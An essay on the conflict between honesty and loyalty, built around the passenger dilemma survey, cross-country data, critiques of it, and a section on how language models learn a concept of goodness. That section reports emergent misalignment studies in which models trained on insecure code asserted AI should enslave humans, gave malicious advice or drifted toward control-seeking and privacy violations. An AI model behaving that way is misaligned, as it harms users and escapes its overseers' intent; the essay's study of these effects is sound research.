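# Honesty against loyalty across cultures, and what a language model learns from the disagreement

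## The conflict between honesty and loyalty, and why it matters for a learned idea of goodness

People commonly praise both honesty and loyalty, and one person can usually have both. The two conflict when the truth would hurt a friend. Social scientists have studied this conflict since at least 1951, often with a short survey question called the passenger dilemma.

You are riding in a car driven by a close friend when he hits a pedestrian. The speed limit is 20 miles per hour and you know he was doing at least 35, but nobody else saw the accident. His lawyer tells you that if you swear in court that he was doing 20, your friend may escape serious consequences. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner, who credit the story to the American sociologists Samuel Stouffer and Jackson Toby, used it in their research on business cultures (*Riding the Waves of Culture*, 1997). The answers differ widely from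 country to country.

If you swear to the lower speed, you lie under oath, the court loses the only independent evidence it could have had, and the pedestrian may suffer as a result. If you refuse, your friend faces a punishment you might have spared him, and he learns how far he can count on you. You can also refuse without telling the whole truth. The questionnaire offers a choice between testifying to 20 and not testifying to 20, and the second option covers both the witness who tells the court that the friend was driving at 35 and the witness who keeps quiet.

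Honesty here means not trying to make others believe what you think is false. Loyalty means standing by particular people because of your tie to them, even when it is to your disadvantage. Universalism gives priority to rules that apply equally to everyone, and particularism to what one owes to particular people, such as friends and family. (Philosophers also use "particularism" for a different thesis, that there are no moral principles.) As Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner describe them, universalists fear that exceptions will bring the whole system down, while particularists see the person involved as a friend or a brother rather than just a citizen. Each side tends to think the other corrupt. Universalists think people who always help their friends cannot be trusted, and particularists think the same of people who would not help even a friend.

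Universalists and particularists both value honesty, but particularists believe they owe it first to the people close to them. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner give the example of a particularist who would never lie to X, because X is a dear friend. Universalists and particularists also agree most of the time. When a colleague harasses a woman at work, both condemn it, the universalist because it breaks the rules and the particularist because it distresses her.

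### What a respondent may be reporting

A person who answers the passenger dilemma may be saying what is right to do, what he would do, or what his friend is entitled to expect of him. These can differ for the same person. He might think perjury is wrong, suspect that he would commit it anyway, and believe that his friend has no right to ask him to.

The questionnaire covers what the man expects to do and what his friend is entitled to, but not which act is right. Respondents first answer "What right has your friend to expect you to protect him?" by choosing a definite right, some right or no right. They then say what they think they would do, given their obligations as a sworn witness and as a friend. *Did the Pedestrian Die?* (Trompenaars, 2003) opens with the same story and the question about entitlement. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner merge the two answers into one score. They count respondents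 as universalist if they say the friend has no right to expect help, or if they say the friend has some right but would still refuse to give the false figure. The man in the last paragraph therefore counts as a universalist because he says his friend has no right to expect help, even though he expects to lie in court.

Stouffer and Toby (1951), who devised the dilemma, proposed in *Role Conflict and Personality* to infer a social norm from what respondents report about the obligations of a role, and to link the study of norms to the study of personality. Such a norm is a fact about what people in a group expect of one another, and it could be a bad one.

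### How a language model acquires an idea of goodness

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's AI assistants, learns about honesty and loyalty from text in which people do all three, usually without saying which one they are doing.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer shows the model the beginnings of documents (novels, news reports, forum threads) and adjusts it to better predict what comes next. Good prediction requires some grasp of the people in the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example about loyalty from a model that had only been pretrained. In a story that the model completed, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. He could help his friend, but he protects his own ambitions by writing her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, the model has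 to keep track of what each of them wants. Pretraining teaches it to predict what a man like David would do. It also learns what David ought to do, but only as another thing that people write about.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies better match their preferences, which they convey through example answers, ratings or written principles. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic think of this as refining a character that the model can already write. On their account, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. They are unsure how complete this account is, but if it is roughly right, training the Assistant to have one trait will also give it others.

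An optimistic argument starts from the fact that good traits usually occur together in human writing. An honest character, for example, tends also to be kind, fair and loyal. A model trained to predict a lot of this writing can do so more efficiently by learning a single idea of "good" instead of a long list of separate traits. Its goodness concept is what it learns in this way about which conduct counts as good, so far as that guides its judgments and choices. A modest number of good answers in post-training should then be enough to identify the whole set of traits.

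John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) made an early, related argument. Wentworth noted that neural networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal representation of "tree", and he gave about a 70% chance that they would develop one of human values too. Later training on crude data about what people want might then use that representation because it was already there. He gave this whole process only about a 10% chance of working, and he conceded that the crude data would also be consistent with "a bunch of other possibilities".

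The version about entangled traits dates from 2025, after Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, responded that this was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things were getting "tangled up with each other as a central preference vector". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the remark in *On Emergent Misalignment*, along with Yudkowsky's warning that it was extremely speculative. The post also includes Ben Hoffman's suggestion that the effect arises because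 people use the same words of approval for good code and good behaviour, and a system that has to compress human text will exploit that regularity.

Others have since gone further than Yudkowsky. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models learn good and bad in pretraining and that later training quickly pushes them into a "good attractor", though he says he is not fully convinced. Joe Carlsmith argues more cautiously in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models have concepts such as honesty early in training, and that this makes these concepts more likely, though not certain, to shape the models' motivations.

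There is decent evidence that good traits go together. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used millions of volunteers' ratings of some 2,000 fictional characters to build a table of how traits correlate across 385 scales, such as cowardly to brave. They then built the same kind of table from the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, as it acted out each trait. The two tables correlated at 0.77. The model's traits lay along two main axes, social warmth and intellectual competence, so even here "good" was not a single dimension. And we can't tell from a correlation between two traits, however high, which should give way when they conflict.

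Training experiments fit the argument less neatly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), narrow training on bad advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while matching good advice did not, and training on 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment caused by insecure code. These results look as if the model has a single scale from good to bad. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites findings that training on insecure code leads models towards control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice leads them towards directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

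Yudkowsky does not think the entanglement goes deep enough. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, in the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, calls the result mildly good news but raises two objections. The first is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it. The second is that many things correlate with real goodness but sometimes differ from it greatly. The model's concept might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. The conflict between honesty and loyalty is a small, everyday case of the second problem, and it can arise without a superintelligence.

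### Ten cases that agree and one that does not

Suppose a learner sees ten situations, each with two possible acts, and each time the teacher marks act A as good. Two candidate rules are "never deceive" and "never betray a friend".

| | Situation | Act A | Act B | "Never deceive" | "Never betray a friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A friend asks when you will repay his loan | Give the real date | Invent a robbery | A | A |
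| 2 | A friend is buying your car | Mention the worn brakes | Say they are new | A | A |
| 3 | You broke a friend's camera | Own up | Blame his brother | A | A |
| 4 | You and a friend share a winning ticket | Report the full prize | Report half | A | A |
| 5 | A friend asks if his partner is stealing; he is | Say yes | Say no | A | A |
| 6 | A friend with a good record needs a reference | Describe the record | Invent a fault | A | A |
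| 7 | A friend missed a meeting | Pass on the deadline | Give him a later one | A | A |
| 8 | The boss blames a friend for your mistake | Correct him | Back him up | A | A |
| 9 | You count the votes and a friend has won | Announce it | Announce his defeat | A | A |
| 10 | Police suspect a friend who was at your house | Swear he was there | Swear he was not | A | A |
| 11 | The passenger dilemma | Refuse to swear to 20 | Swear to 20 | A | B |

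Both rules fit all ten cases but disagree on the eleventh, so the answer to case 11 is underdetermined by the examples. Even case 10, which has an oath and a friend in trouble, doesn't help us choose between the rules, because there the truth saves the friend.

A little algebra shows why the first ten cases can't settle how to weigh honesty against loyalty. Let *h* be 1 if an act deceives nobody and 0 if it deceives someone. Let *l* be 1 if it betrays no friend and 0 if it betrays one. An act's score is *wh* + (1 − *w*)*l*, where *w* is the weight given to honesty and lies between 0 and 1. In the first ten cases, act A scores 1 and act B scores 0 whatever *w* is. In the eleventh, if refusing counts as betrayal, A scores *w* and B scores 1 − *w*, so which act scores higher depends on whether *w* is above or below one half. Honesty and loyalty favor the same act in the first ten cases, which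 makes "good" easy to learn from them, but even ten thousand more cases like them would give no information about *w*.

The table leaves out the reasons that come with verdicts in real text. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, show that these reasons can matter. They took a small model trained only to be helpful and trained it further on answers to harmful requests, written under one of four constitutions: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties), virtue-ethical, or subordinate to humans. The prompts were the same in each condition, and all four constitutions give grounds for refusing to tell a user the best time to rob a shop. Models trained on safety examples from only one category, either harassment or illegal acts, became safer in other categories too, and each took on the outlook of its constitution. For example,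 the model trained on consequentialist answers agreed significantly more with consequentialist than with deontological statements.

So the way an answer is written can carry information about cases that the verdict doesn't settle. Del Pinal and colleagues connect this to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called projectability, the question of which patterns in past cases we may extend to new ones. But their test measured agreement with general statements about ethics, and a model that endorses duty in general might still have to choose between a duty to the court and a duty to a friend.

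### Three reasons the answer may be open

The simplest reason is that the examples contain too few conflicts, which adding more would fix. In the scheme above, one marked verdict on the passenger dilemma would show whether *w* is above or below one half, and further cases with higher and lower stakes would show whether one weight is enough. Pretraining data seems unlikely to lack such conflicts, since so many novels and advice columns involve a friend's secret. A shortage is more plausible in post-training, where a developer may have written hundreds of examples of honesty without including a friend in any of them.

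Cases where honesty and loyalty conflict may also be plentiful but contradict one another. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner describe a workshop in which a British participant, Fiona, wanted to know how badly hurt the pedestrian was before she answered. Dominique, a French participant, thought she was obviously asking because the friend would have an absolute right to support if the pedestrian was seriously injured or dead. But Fiona thought a serious injury weakened the friend's claim. A model trained on both views can learn that the severity of the injury matters, but not whether it is a reason for or against supporting the friend. More text of this kind would show the disagreement more precisely without settling it. The model can learn who tends to say what, and it might then answer differently depending on who it infers the user is. To get a single policy, someone has to decide whose judgments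 count or choose a rule for combining many people's judgments into one, and the combined judgments can be incoherent.

The last possibility is that there is no fact about which answer is right. In that case, even a complete record of everything written about friends and oaths would not contain the answer, and a developer who fixed the weight of loyalty against honesty would be making a choice that could not be correct or incorrect. Disagreement alone does not establish this, since people also disagree about questions that have answers, and agreement would not rule it out, since everyone might share an arbitrary convention. Tests on models cannot settle the matter either, because a model that wavers between Fiona and Dominique would waver in the same way whether or not one of them was right.

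## Surveys of the passenger dilemma in different countries

The passenger dilemma was first used to compare individuals rather than countries. In 1951 Stouffer and Toby gave students a questionnaire with several imagined situations in which a personal obligation conflicted with an impersonal one. They found that they could rank the students on a single scale, from those who gave most priority to the personal obligation to those who gave most to the impersonal one. Such a ranking is possible only if people are fairly consistent from one situation to the next. Stouffer and Toby treated this consistency as a matter of personality, and they noted some discrepancies that they thought deserved further study.

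The students disagreed even though they read the same stories and presumably lived under much the same laws. So the honesty of a country's judges can't explain all of the disagreement about friends and oaths.

Researchers later used the story for a different purpose, comparing countries. Differences between countries may not have the same causes as differences between people in one classroom. Tall students in a class mostly have tall parents, but a whole nation can be short because its children went hungry. Similarly, personality might explain why two classmates answer differently, while courts, wealth or family structure explain why two countries do.

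### Six pairs of answers and one score

Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner found their respondents through thirty companies, including Shell, Heineken, Motorola and Volvo. In each country where the companies operated, the researchers looked for at least 100 people with similar backgrounds and jobs. About three quarters of the respondents were managers, and the rest were office staff such as typists and secretaries. By 1997 the database included 30,000 people, twice as many as four years earlier.

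The questions about the friend's right and about what the respondent would do in court allow six pairs of answers.

| The friend's right to expect the lie | Would you swear to 20? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Definite right | Yes | Particularist |
| Definite right | No | Particularist |
| Some right | Yes | Particularist |
| Some right | No | Universalist |
| No right | Yes | Universalist |
| No right | No | Universalist |

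A country's score is the percentage of its respondents who fall in the last three rows. What respondents expect to do therefore affects their classification only if they think the friend has some right, rather than a definite right or none. Someone who thinks he has a definite right counts as a particularist even if they would refuse to lie for him, and someone who thinks he has no right counts as a universalist even if they expect to lie.

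Few people probably gave either of these odd combinations, but the score doesn't tell us how many did. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner write that two thirds of Venezuelans would lie to the police to protect their friend. What they actually found is that 68% of Venezuelan respondents either gave the friend a definite right to the lie or gave him some right and expected to tell it. (The story also has you lying to a court, not to the police.)

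Their chart covers 31 countries, of which these ten show the range.

| Country | Universalist answers to the passenger dilemma (%) |
|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 |
| United States | 93 |
| Germany | 87 |
| France | 73 |
| Japan | 68 |
| India | 54 |
| China | 47 |
| Russia | 44 |
| South Korea | 37 |
| Venezuela | 32 |

The gap between Switzerland and Venezuela is 65 percentage points, which is very large for a survey question. Universalists were in the majority in 26 of the 31 countries, the exceptions being Venezuela, Nepal, South Korea, Russia and China. Even in Venezuela, nearly a third of respondents gave the answer most Swiss gave, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone in a "particularist country" would lie under oath for a friend.

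Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner explain part of the pattern by religion. They argue that Protestants relate to God by obeying written laws, while Catholics can confess to a priest and hope for mercy in their particular circumstances. The scores in the chart fit this explanation only loosely. Catholic Venezuela, Mexico and Argentina score lower than Protestant Sweden, but Ireland, which was overwhelmingly Catholic, scores 92, the same as Sweden. Religion doesn't help explain the gap between South Korea and Japan either.

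They also reject an explanation once popular with American researchers, that universalism simply comes with modernisation. On that view, particularism belongs to small rural communities where everybody knows everybody, and countries lose it as they develop. The chart gives their doubts some support, since South Korea was far more industrialised than Romania in the 1990s, yet it scored 37 and Romania 88.

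### When the pedestrian is badly hurt

The story doesn't specify whether the pedestrian hit by the car is bruised or dead, the detail that divided Fiona and Dominique. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner report seeing the same split "time and again" in their workshops. More serious injuries made universalists less willing to lie, because the injuries reminded them why the law exists, but made particularists more willing, because the friend needed them more.

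This evidence is anecdotal. It consists of what people said in training sessions, with no counts, and nobody was randomly assigned a mild or a severe version of the accident. A trainer who already expects the reversal will also notice the participants who show it. I expect some universalists to lie more readily when a friend faces ten years in prison, and some particularists to refuse to lie when a child has died.

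If the reversal is real, though, it makes the country scores harder to interpret, because respondents had to imagine the injury. Universalists and particularists should give fairly similar answers if everyone imagines a bruise, but very different ones if everyone imagines a death. So some of the gap between Switzerland and Venezuela could depend on how badly hurt people thought the pedestrian was.

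Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner conclude from the workshops that universalists and particularists both consider the rules and the particular people involved, but universalists start with the rules and particularists with the people. They suggest that a universalist can easily feel the pull of the other side by imagining his own father or daughter at the wheel instead of a friend.

### A bad restaurant and a doubtful diagnosis

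Two other stories test whether people in a country that puts the law before a friend also put other rules before a friend. In one, which Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner also credit to Stouffer and Toby, you review restaurants for a newspaper. A close friend has put all her savings into a new restaurant, and you think it is no good. Does she have a right to expect you to go easy on it, and would you? In the other, you are a doctor working for an insurance company, and you examine a close friend who needs more insurance. He is in pretty good shape, but you have doubts about one or two minor points that are hard to diagnose. Would you tone them down? Answers are scored as before.

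| Country | Car accident (%) | Restaurant (%) | Doctor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |
| United States | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Ireland | 92 | 57 | 70 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| Poland | 74 | 43 | 59 |
| France | 73 | 63 | 54 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| Indonesia | 57 | 54 | 65 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| Russia | 44 | 47 | 29 |
| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |

The ranking of countries changes a good deal between stories. The United States scores 46 points higher than China on the car accident story and the same on the doctor story. The subject of the rule can matter as much as the country. The American score falls by 36 points from the first story to the second, which is as large as the gap between the United States and Indonesia on the car accident.

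A country's answer to the passenger dilemma predicts its answer to the restaurant story fairly well and its answer to the doctor story rather poorly. The published percentages correlate at about 0.74 across the 25 countries that appear in both the car and restaurant charts, and at about 0.49 across the 23 that appear in both the car and doctor charts.

Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner overstate some of these shifts. In France, 73% of respondents were universalists about the accident and only 63% about the restaurant, yet they say that the French and Italians are particularist about the accident but recognise a universal obligation to tell the truth about food. France moved from the middle of the first chart to tenth place in the second because most other countries fell further. On the doctor story, the Indonesian score rose from 57 to 65 but the Japanese score fell from 68 to 64, though they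 describe both groups as jumping to a strongly universalist position.

They suggest that in the doctor story, a Japanese or Indonesian doctor may be choosing between loyalty to his company and loyalty to one person outside it. If so, a doctor who reports his doubts because he is more loyal to his employer gives the same answer as one who believes in honesty, and he counts as a universalist even though he isn't putting a general rule first.

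The stories also differ in how much harm the lie would do. Testifying that the car was going 20 miles per hour is perjury and wrongs an injured man, while a kind review leads some readers to a disappointing dinner. Someone with a consistent view of honesty and friendship could refuse to do the first and agree to do the second, so the fall in American scores need not mean that Americans are inconsistent. The fall is evidence against the simple scheme with a fixed weight *w* for honesty, because under that scheme a person would side with the friend in all three stories or in none. If the same Americans answered about the car and the doctor, at least 36% of them counted as universalists in the car story and particularists in the doctor story.

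### Who answered, and when

The respondents did not represent their countries' populations. Someone who works for Shell in Nigeria has been recruited and trained by a foreign company, and probably differs from other Nigerians more than a Shell employee in The Hague differs from other Dutch people. Matching respondents by occupation makes the groups comparable, but no farmers, judges or unemployed people took part. Peter Woolliams, who wrote the statistical appendix to Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner's book, says that the aim was to help managers do business abroad and that they preferred a large and varied collection to a balanced sample. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner call their empirical results "just an illustration of what we are trying to say".

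Small differences between countries could be due to chance. If a country contributed only the minimum of 100 people, and they were a random sample, a score near 70 could be off by about nine points in either direction. So we can be confident that American respondents answered differently from South Korean ones, but not that Singapore (69) is more universalist than Japan (68).

The answers also date from 1997 or earlier, when Russia had only recently stopped being part of the Soviet Union. The authors' consultancy, THT Consulting, still uses a shortened version of the story on an undated web page, *7 Dimensions of Culture*. This version leaves out the lawyer, the two speeds and the question about what you would do. Visitors choose between "no right", "some right" and "every right", and the page compares them with people from Switzerland, Germany, France, Japan or South Korea. Those countries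 are in the same order as in 1997, but the page gives no new percentages, so we can't tell from it whether people there would still answer as they did then.

Translation is another worry, because "close friend" may suggest a tie of a different strength in another language, and a "right to expect" something is an awkward idea even in English. Woolliams reports that the team revised the wording to make it clearer across cultures and more acceptable where it challenged people's integrity. The revisions were sensible, but people who filled in the questionnaire in different years may have read different words.

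The respondents were answering about a hypothetical friend, and they may act differently in a real case. *Teaching ethics as culture* (Bell, 2012) lists self-report among the weaknesses of the data. Bell, who teaches cross-cultural management in Barcelona, gives students similar stories and asks separately whether the friend should expect help, whether the student should give it and whether the student would. The groups are too small for statistics, but the students' answers depend on how close the friendship is, how serious the consequences are and what professional responsibilities are involved. Bell thinks this points to a universal principle of mitigating circumstances.

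### Whether distrust of courts explains the answers

A Russian who would lie for his friend and a Swiss who would not may share the same idea of goodness but face different courts. Both might agree that nobody should deceive a fair court, but the Russian might doubt that his friend will get one. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner raise this possibility when they ask what happens if a corrupt elite uses the law as a weapon. Penalties also differ, so the "serious consequences" that the lawyer mentions could be a fine in one country and years in a dangerous prison in another.

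As a rough check, Bell compares the scores with Transparency International's 1999 index, which ranks countries by perceived corruption. The two rankings are broadly similar, as the explanation predicts, but there are some strange exceptions. Romania, which came 63rd in the index, is more universalist than Germany, and Nigeria, which came 98th out of 99, is more universalist than Singapore.

Bell makes too much of the order. Romania leads Germany by a single point and Nigeria leads Singapore by four, and chance could easily produce either gap. The similarity within each pair is what needs explaining. If people lie for their friends mainly because they distrust the courts, Romania should be well below Germany. Perceived corruption is only a rough guide to how courts treat defendants, and employees of multinationals may get better treatment than most. Still, I think the exceptions are large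 enough to rule out distrust of courts as the whole explanation, though it could well be part of it.

The doctor story also counts against it. No court is involved there, and Russia still scores only 29.

A low score may not mean low ethical standards. Bell cites a study by Parboteeah and colleagues which found, contrary to expectation, that high universalism went with high tolerance of unethical behaviour. He also describes a problem in GLOBE, another large survey of national cultures, which asked people how much their societies rely on orderliness and clear rules, and how much they should. Countries that scored high on one question tended to score low on the other, perhaps because people who live with a lot of disorder want rules more. A survey that asks what people would do in court could therefore rank countries quite differently from one that asks what they should do.

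### Hofstede's criticism and the reply

The best-known critic of Trompenaars's data was Geert Hofstede, who had introduced him to the study of culture in business and had a rival model of national cultures. Trompenaars claimed to have found seven dimensions on which cultures differ, the first being universalism against particularism. In *Riding the Waves of Commerce*, Hofstede (1996) took the country figures printed in the first edition of Trompenaars's book and looked for fewer underlying dimensions, using correlations and factor analysis (a method for finding a few common patterns behind many measurements).

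Hofstede could clearly confirm only two dimensions. One combined individualism with achievement, and the other combined universalism with how widely people let business relationships spread into the rest of their lives. Both correlated with the individualism dimension in his own model. He concluded that the data did not support the theory, and that even a better analysis would leave the major worry that the questionnaire evidently lacked content validity, meaning that its questions did not properly cover what they were supposed to measure.

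This is a bigger problem for the seven-part model than for the passenger dilemma, because universalism is part of one of the two dimensions that survived. But we can't be sure what that dimension measures. Countries that score high on universalism also tend to score high on individualism, so the chart may reflect a general difference between societies rather than a specific view about rules.

Woolliams replied in the appendix to the second edition. He objected that Hofstede had used answers to individual questions, or averages of them, whereas Trompenaars's scales combine several questions with different weights. He thought Hofstede's statistical methods were wrong for this kind of data, and that Hofstede had ignored the Gulf countries, where dimensions that correlate elsewhere do not. He also pointed out that two things can be correlated and still be different, as sex and height are.

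The last point is fair. The first helps the combined scale but not the chart of the passenger dilemma, which shows answers to a single story. Woolliams warns that the share of managers who choose the universalist answer to one question is not the same as their country's position on the scale, so it is a mistake to quote 93% for the United States as a measure of American universalism.

Woolliams reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.71 for the combined scale. This measure of reliability approaches 1 as answers to the different questions correlate more strongly. A value of 0.71 is respectable, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about content validity, because three questions about how much people like their friends could correlate just as strongly without measuring anyone's attitude to rules.

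The way the questions were chosen is also a problem, though Hofstede's abstract does not mention it. Woolliams says that the team chose and repeatedly revised the combinations of questions "to maximise the discrimination between countries". They then compared eight possible sources of difference, including religion, industry, age and gender, and found that country mattered most on every dimension. For universalism, industry came second, religion third and gender last. But if you pick questions because countries answer them differently, you should expect country to matter. The differences in the chart can be real and still be larger than they would be with questions chosen for some other reason.

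Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner acknowledge that national figures leave out much of the variation within a country, and they attribute a large part of that variation to factors other than nationality. They found that ethnic differences within South Africa can be as large as differences between nations.

### Kinship and the medieval Church

Countries differ in so many ways that it is easy to find something that correlates with their scores, so a correlation alone cannot explain why they differ on the passenger dilemma. For example, Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner report a strong correlation between universalism and how much a country spends per head on pet food. They attribute it to a lack of trust in humanity, which makes universalists want dogs for protection. A simpler explanation is that people in rich countries spend more on their pets, and most of the highest-scoring countries are rich.

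*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) traces part of the difference to medieval rules about marriage. Schulz and colleagues argue that farming made it useful to have large, tightly bound families that could defend land and organise work. Cousin marriage, clans and shared households held these families together. Children who grew up in them learned to value obedience and loyalty to the group, and had less need for impartial principles or trust in strangers.

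From late antiquity, the Western Church (later the Roman Catholic Church) broke up these families. It banned marriage between increasingly distant relatives, and by early in the second millennium the ban extended to sixth cousins. It also often required newlyweds to set up their own households, and it stopped men from taking several wives or adopting heirs. By 1500, much of Europe consisted of small nuclear families whose members constantly had to deal with strangers. Schulz and colleagues think this made their descendants more individualistic and fairer to people they didn't know.

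This explanation is almost the reverse of the religious one that Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner gave, since it makes the Catholic Church a cause of universalism. It also fits Ireland better.

Schulz and colleagues tested the theory in three ways. They first compared countries. For each country, they estimated how long the population's ancestors had lived under the medieval Church, allowing for migration after 1500. They measured kinship by the rate of cousin marriage and by an index of kinship intensity, which also covers polygamy, clans, extended families living together and marriage within the community. They then compared Church exposure and kinship with 17 psychological measures, including particularism, which they measured with the passenger dilemma.

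The results mostly fit the theory. A scale combining all 17 measures correlated at 0.63 with exposure to the Western Church. Of the 34 correlations between kinship and the separate measures, 33 went in the predicted direction and 29 were statistically significant. Particularism was among the measures with a non-significant correlation. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to small samples made up mostly of European countries, which differ little in kinship intensity. That explanation is reasonable, but the passenger dilemma is still one of the weaker pieces of evidence for their theory.

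For measures with data from at least 40 countries, they also ran regressions. The basic version controlled for the land's suitability for farming, its ruggedness, its distance from the equator and its average distance to waterways, because earlier work had linked each of these to economic development, colonial expansion or productivity. Such controls make a coincidence like the pet food one less likely, though they can't remove every other difference between, say, Sweden and Pakistan.

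The other two tests deal with that problem more directly. Schulz and colleagues compared regions within European countries, and then adult children of immigrants living in the same European country. These children face the same courts and police, so those institutions can't explain the differences between them. Those whose parents came from places with less intensive kinship, or with longer exposure to the Western Church, tended to be more individualistic, less conforming, and more inclined to trust strangers and treat them fairly. This is good evidence that people carry some of their attitudes from one set of institutions to another. But the finding concerns trust, fairness and conformity, and we have to guess whether it extends to lying under oath for a friend.

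That guess is uncertain, partly because the theory is about relatives and the driver in the story is a friend. People with large, close families may feel less obliged to friends than people who have chosen most of the important people in their lives. Schulz and colleagues also say it is hard to establish that the Church's marriage rules caused the psychological differences without a decisive natural experiment, and they accept that the Church may have influenced people in other ways.

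### Surveys of loyalty and universal values

Enke (2017), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, reached similar conclusions with different data. He built his own index of kinship tightness from ethnographic records of 1,311 pre-industrial ethnic groups and linked those groups to present-day countries and migrants. His survey evidence on moral values comes largely from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about values such as group loyalty, avoiding harm, rights and justice.

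Enke found that people from societies with tight kinship placed more importance on loyalty relative to harm, rights and justice, both across countries and among migrants living in the same country. In the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey, people with such ancestry trusted members of their own group more and people in general less, and placed more importance on helping those close to them.

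These surveys are broader than the passenger dilemma, but they measure something else. A person can rate both loyalty and justice as very important without saying which should give way, whereas in the passenger dilemma he has to choose. The questions about trust and helping don't involve a lie either. Enke also cites experiments in which people from countries with tight kinship cheated strangers more. But cheating a stranger for your own benefit is rather different from risking a perjury charge to help someone else, and a particularist willing to risk the charge might despise the cheating.

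Wealth remains hard to separate from kinship. Enke found that countries with tighter ancestral kinship have much lower incomes per head today, and that this relation first appeared during the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that tight kinship helped people cooperate when they lived by farming, but became a disadvantage once they needed to specialise, move around and trade with strangers.

On Enke's account, universal values and group loyalty both exist to get people to cooperate. Loyalty and shame keep people in line when they mostly deal with the same relatives and neighbours, but people who mostly deal with strangers need general rules and a sense of guilt. This account concerns why the values spread, which may not be why anyone holds them, so it doesn't show that universalists and particularists share one idea of goodness adapted to different societies. A man who thinks he owes his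 friend the lie probably doesn't base that on how his ancestors organised their farms, and he may still believe he owes it after he moves to Zurich.

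## Interviews and experiments on how people settle the conflict

Two people can both side with a friend, yet one may think any decent person would have to do the same while the other thinks it was up to him. The passenger dilemma doesn't distinguish between these views, but two psychologists tried to do so by presenting people with similar conflicts.

In *Culture and moral judgment* (1992), Joan Miller and David Bersoff gave 140 Indian and American children and adults stories in which justice conflicts with what a person owes someone close. In the best-known story of this kind, a man has to deliver the rings to his best friend's wedding and can get there in time only by stealing a train ticket from someone's coat pocket. In a magazine's version, quoted in Sinosplice's *A Moral Dilemma* (2008), the man travels by bus. A thief has taken his wallet, and nobody at the station will lend money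 to a stranger.

Most Indians gave priority to the relationship and most Americans to justice. *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011), citing a later article by Miller, reports that 91% of Indian adults thought the man should steal the ticket, compared with 46% of Americans. The Indians were no less likely than the Americans to call stealing wrong in general, but they were more willing to make an exception for a friend, even in stories where the theft would lead to someone's death.

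These stories are about justice in general, and the man with the rings doesn't have to lie to anyone, so the 91% doesn't measure how many Indians would commit perjury for a friend. Nearly half of the Americans recommended theft for the sake of a wedding, although 93% of American answers to the passenger dilemma counted as universalist. Stealing a ticket does less harm than perjury, so the same person could reasonably steal the ticket and refuse to lie under oath.

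### A duty or a personal decision

Miller and Bersoff also looked at how people regarded their own answers. Indians tended to treat their choice as a moral matter, while Americans who chose the relationship tended to call theirs a personal one. Roughly, a person can get a moral matter wrong and others may hold him to the right answer, whereas a personal matter is up to him.

For the man at the station, that makes three possible views.

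| View | May he take the ticket? | May he leave it and miss the wedding? |
|---|---|---|
| He owes it to his friend | Yes | No |
| It is his own decision | Yes | Yes |
| He owes it to the ticket's owner | No | Yes |

People with either of the first two views could say that he should take the ticket, and a survey would count them together. But they would disagree about a man who left the ticket where it was. Those who think he owed it to his friend to take the ticket would blame him for missing the wedding, while those who think the decision was his own wouldn't. The simple scheme with a weight *w* for honesty can't represent this disagreement, because it only ranks the two acts and can't mark a choice as optional.

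Later research is consistent with this. Sachdeva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Miller and Bersoff asked whether someone had acted morally in helping a neighbour. Americans cared more than Indians about whether he had decided to help on his own or only after a prompt. A prompt makes little difference if you see helping as a duty. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the 1992 study under a project whose hypothesis was that Indians satisfy their own inclinations by meeting social obligations, while Americans experience those obligations more as a constraint. Sachdeva and colleagues also cite a study from within the United States that gives this some support. Latino students who fulfilled more social obligations were more satisfied with their lives, while for European American students the correlation was negative.

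Americans can still think that friendship makes demands on them. Neff, Turiel and Anshel (2002), in *Reasoning about Interpersonal Responsibility*, gave 36 young adults stories in which someone's own desires conflicted with the needs of a best friend, spouse, parent or child. A large majority said that the person should put those needs first. An obligation can outweigh what you want without outweighing a stranger's property rights.

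Earlier interviewers would have had trouble seeing the Indian answers as a moral position. Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated research on moral development in the 1970s, asked people about dilemmas such as whether Heinz should steal a drug when that is the only way to save his dying wife. He scored their reasons on six stages, which ran from avoiding punishment, through meeting obligations to other people and to society, to universal ethical principles. A person who reasoned mainly from what he owed his friend would get a middling score, however carefully he reasoned.

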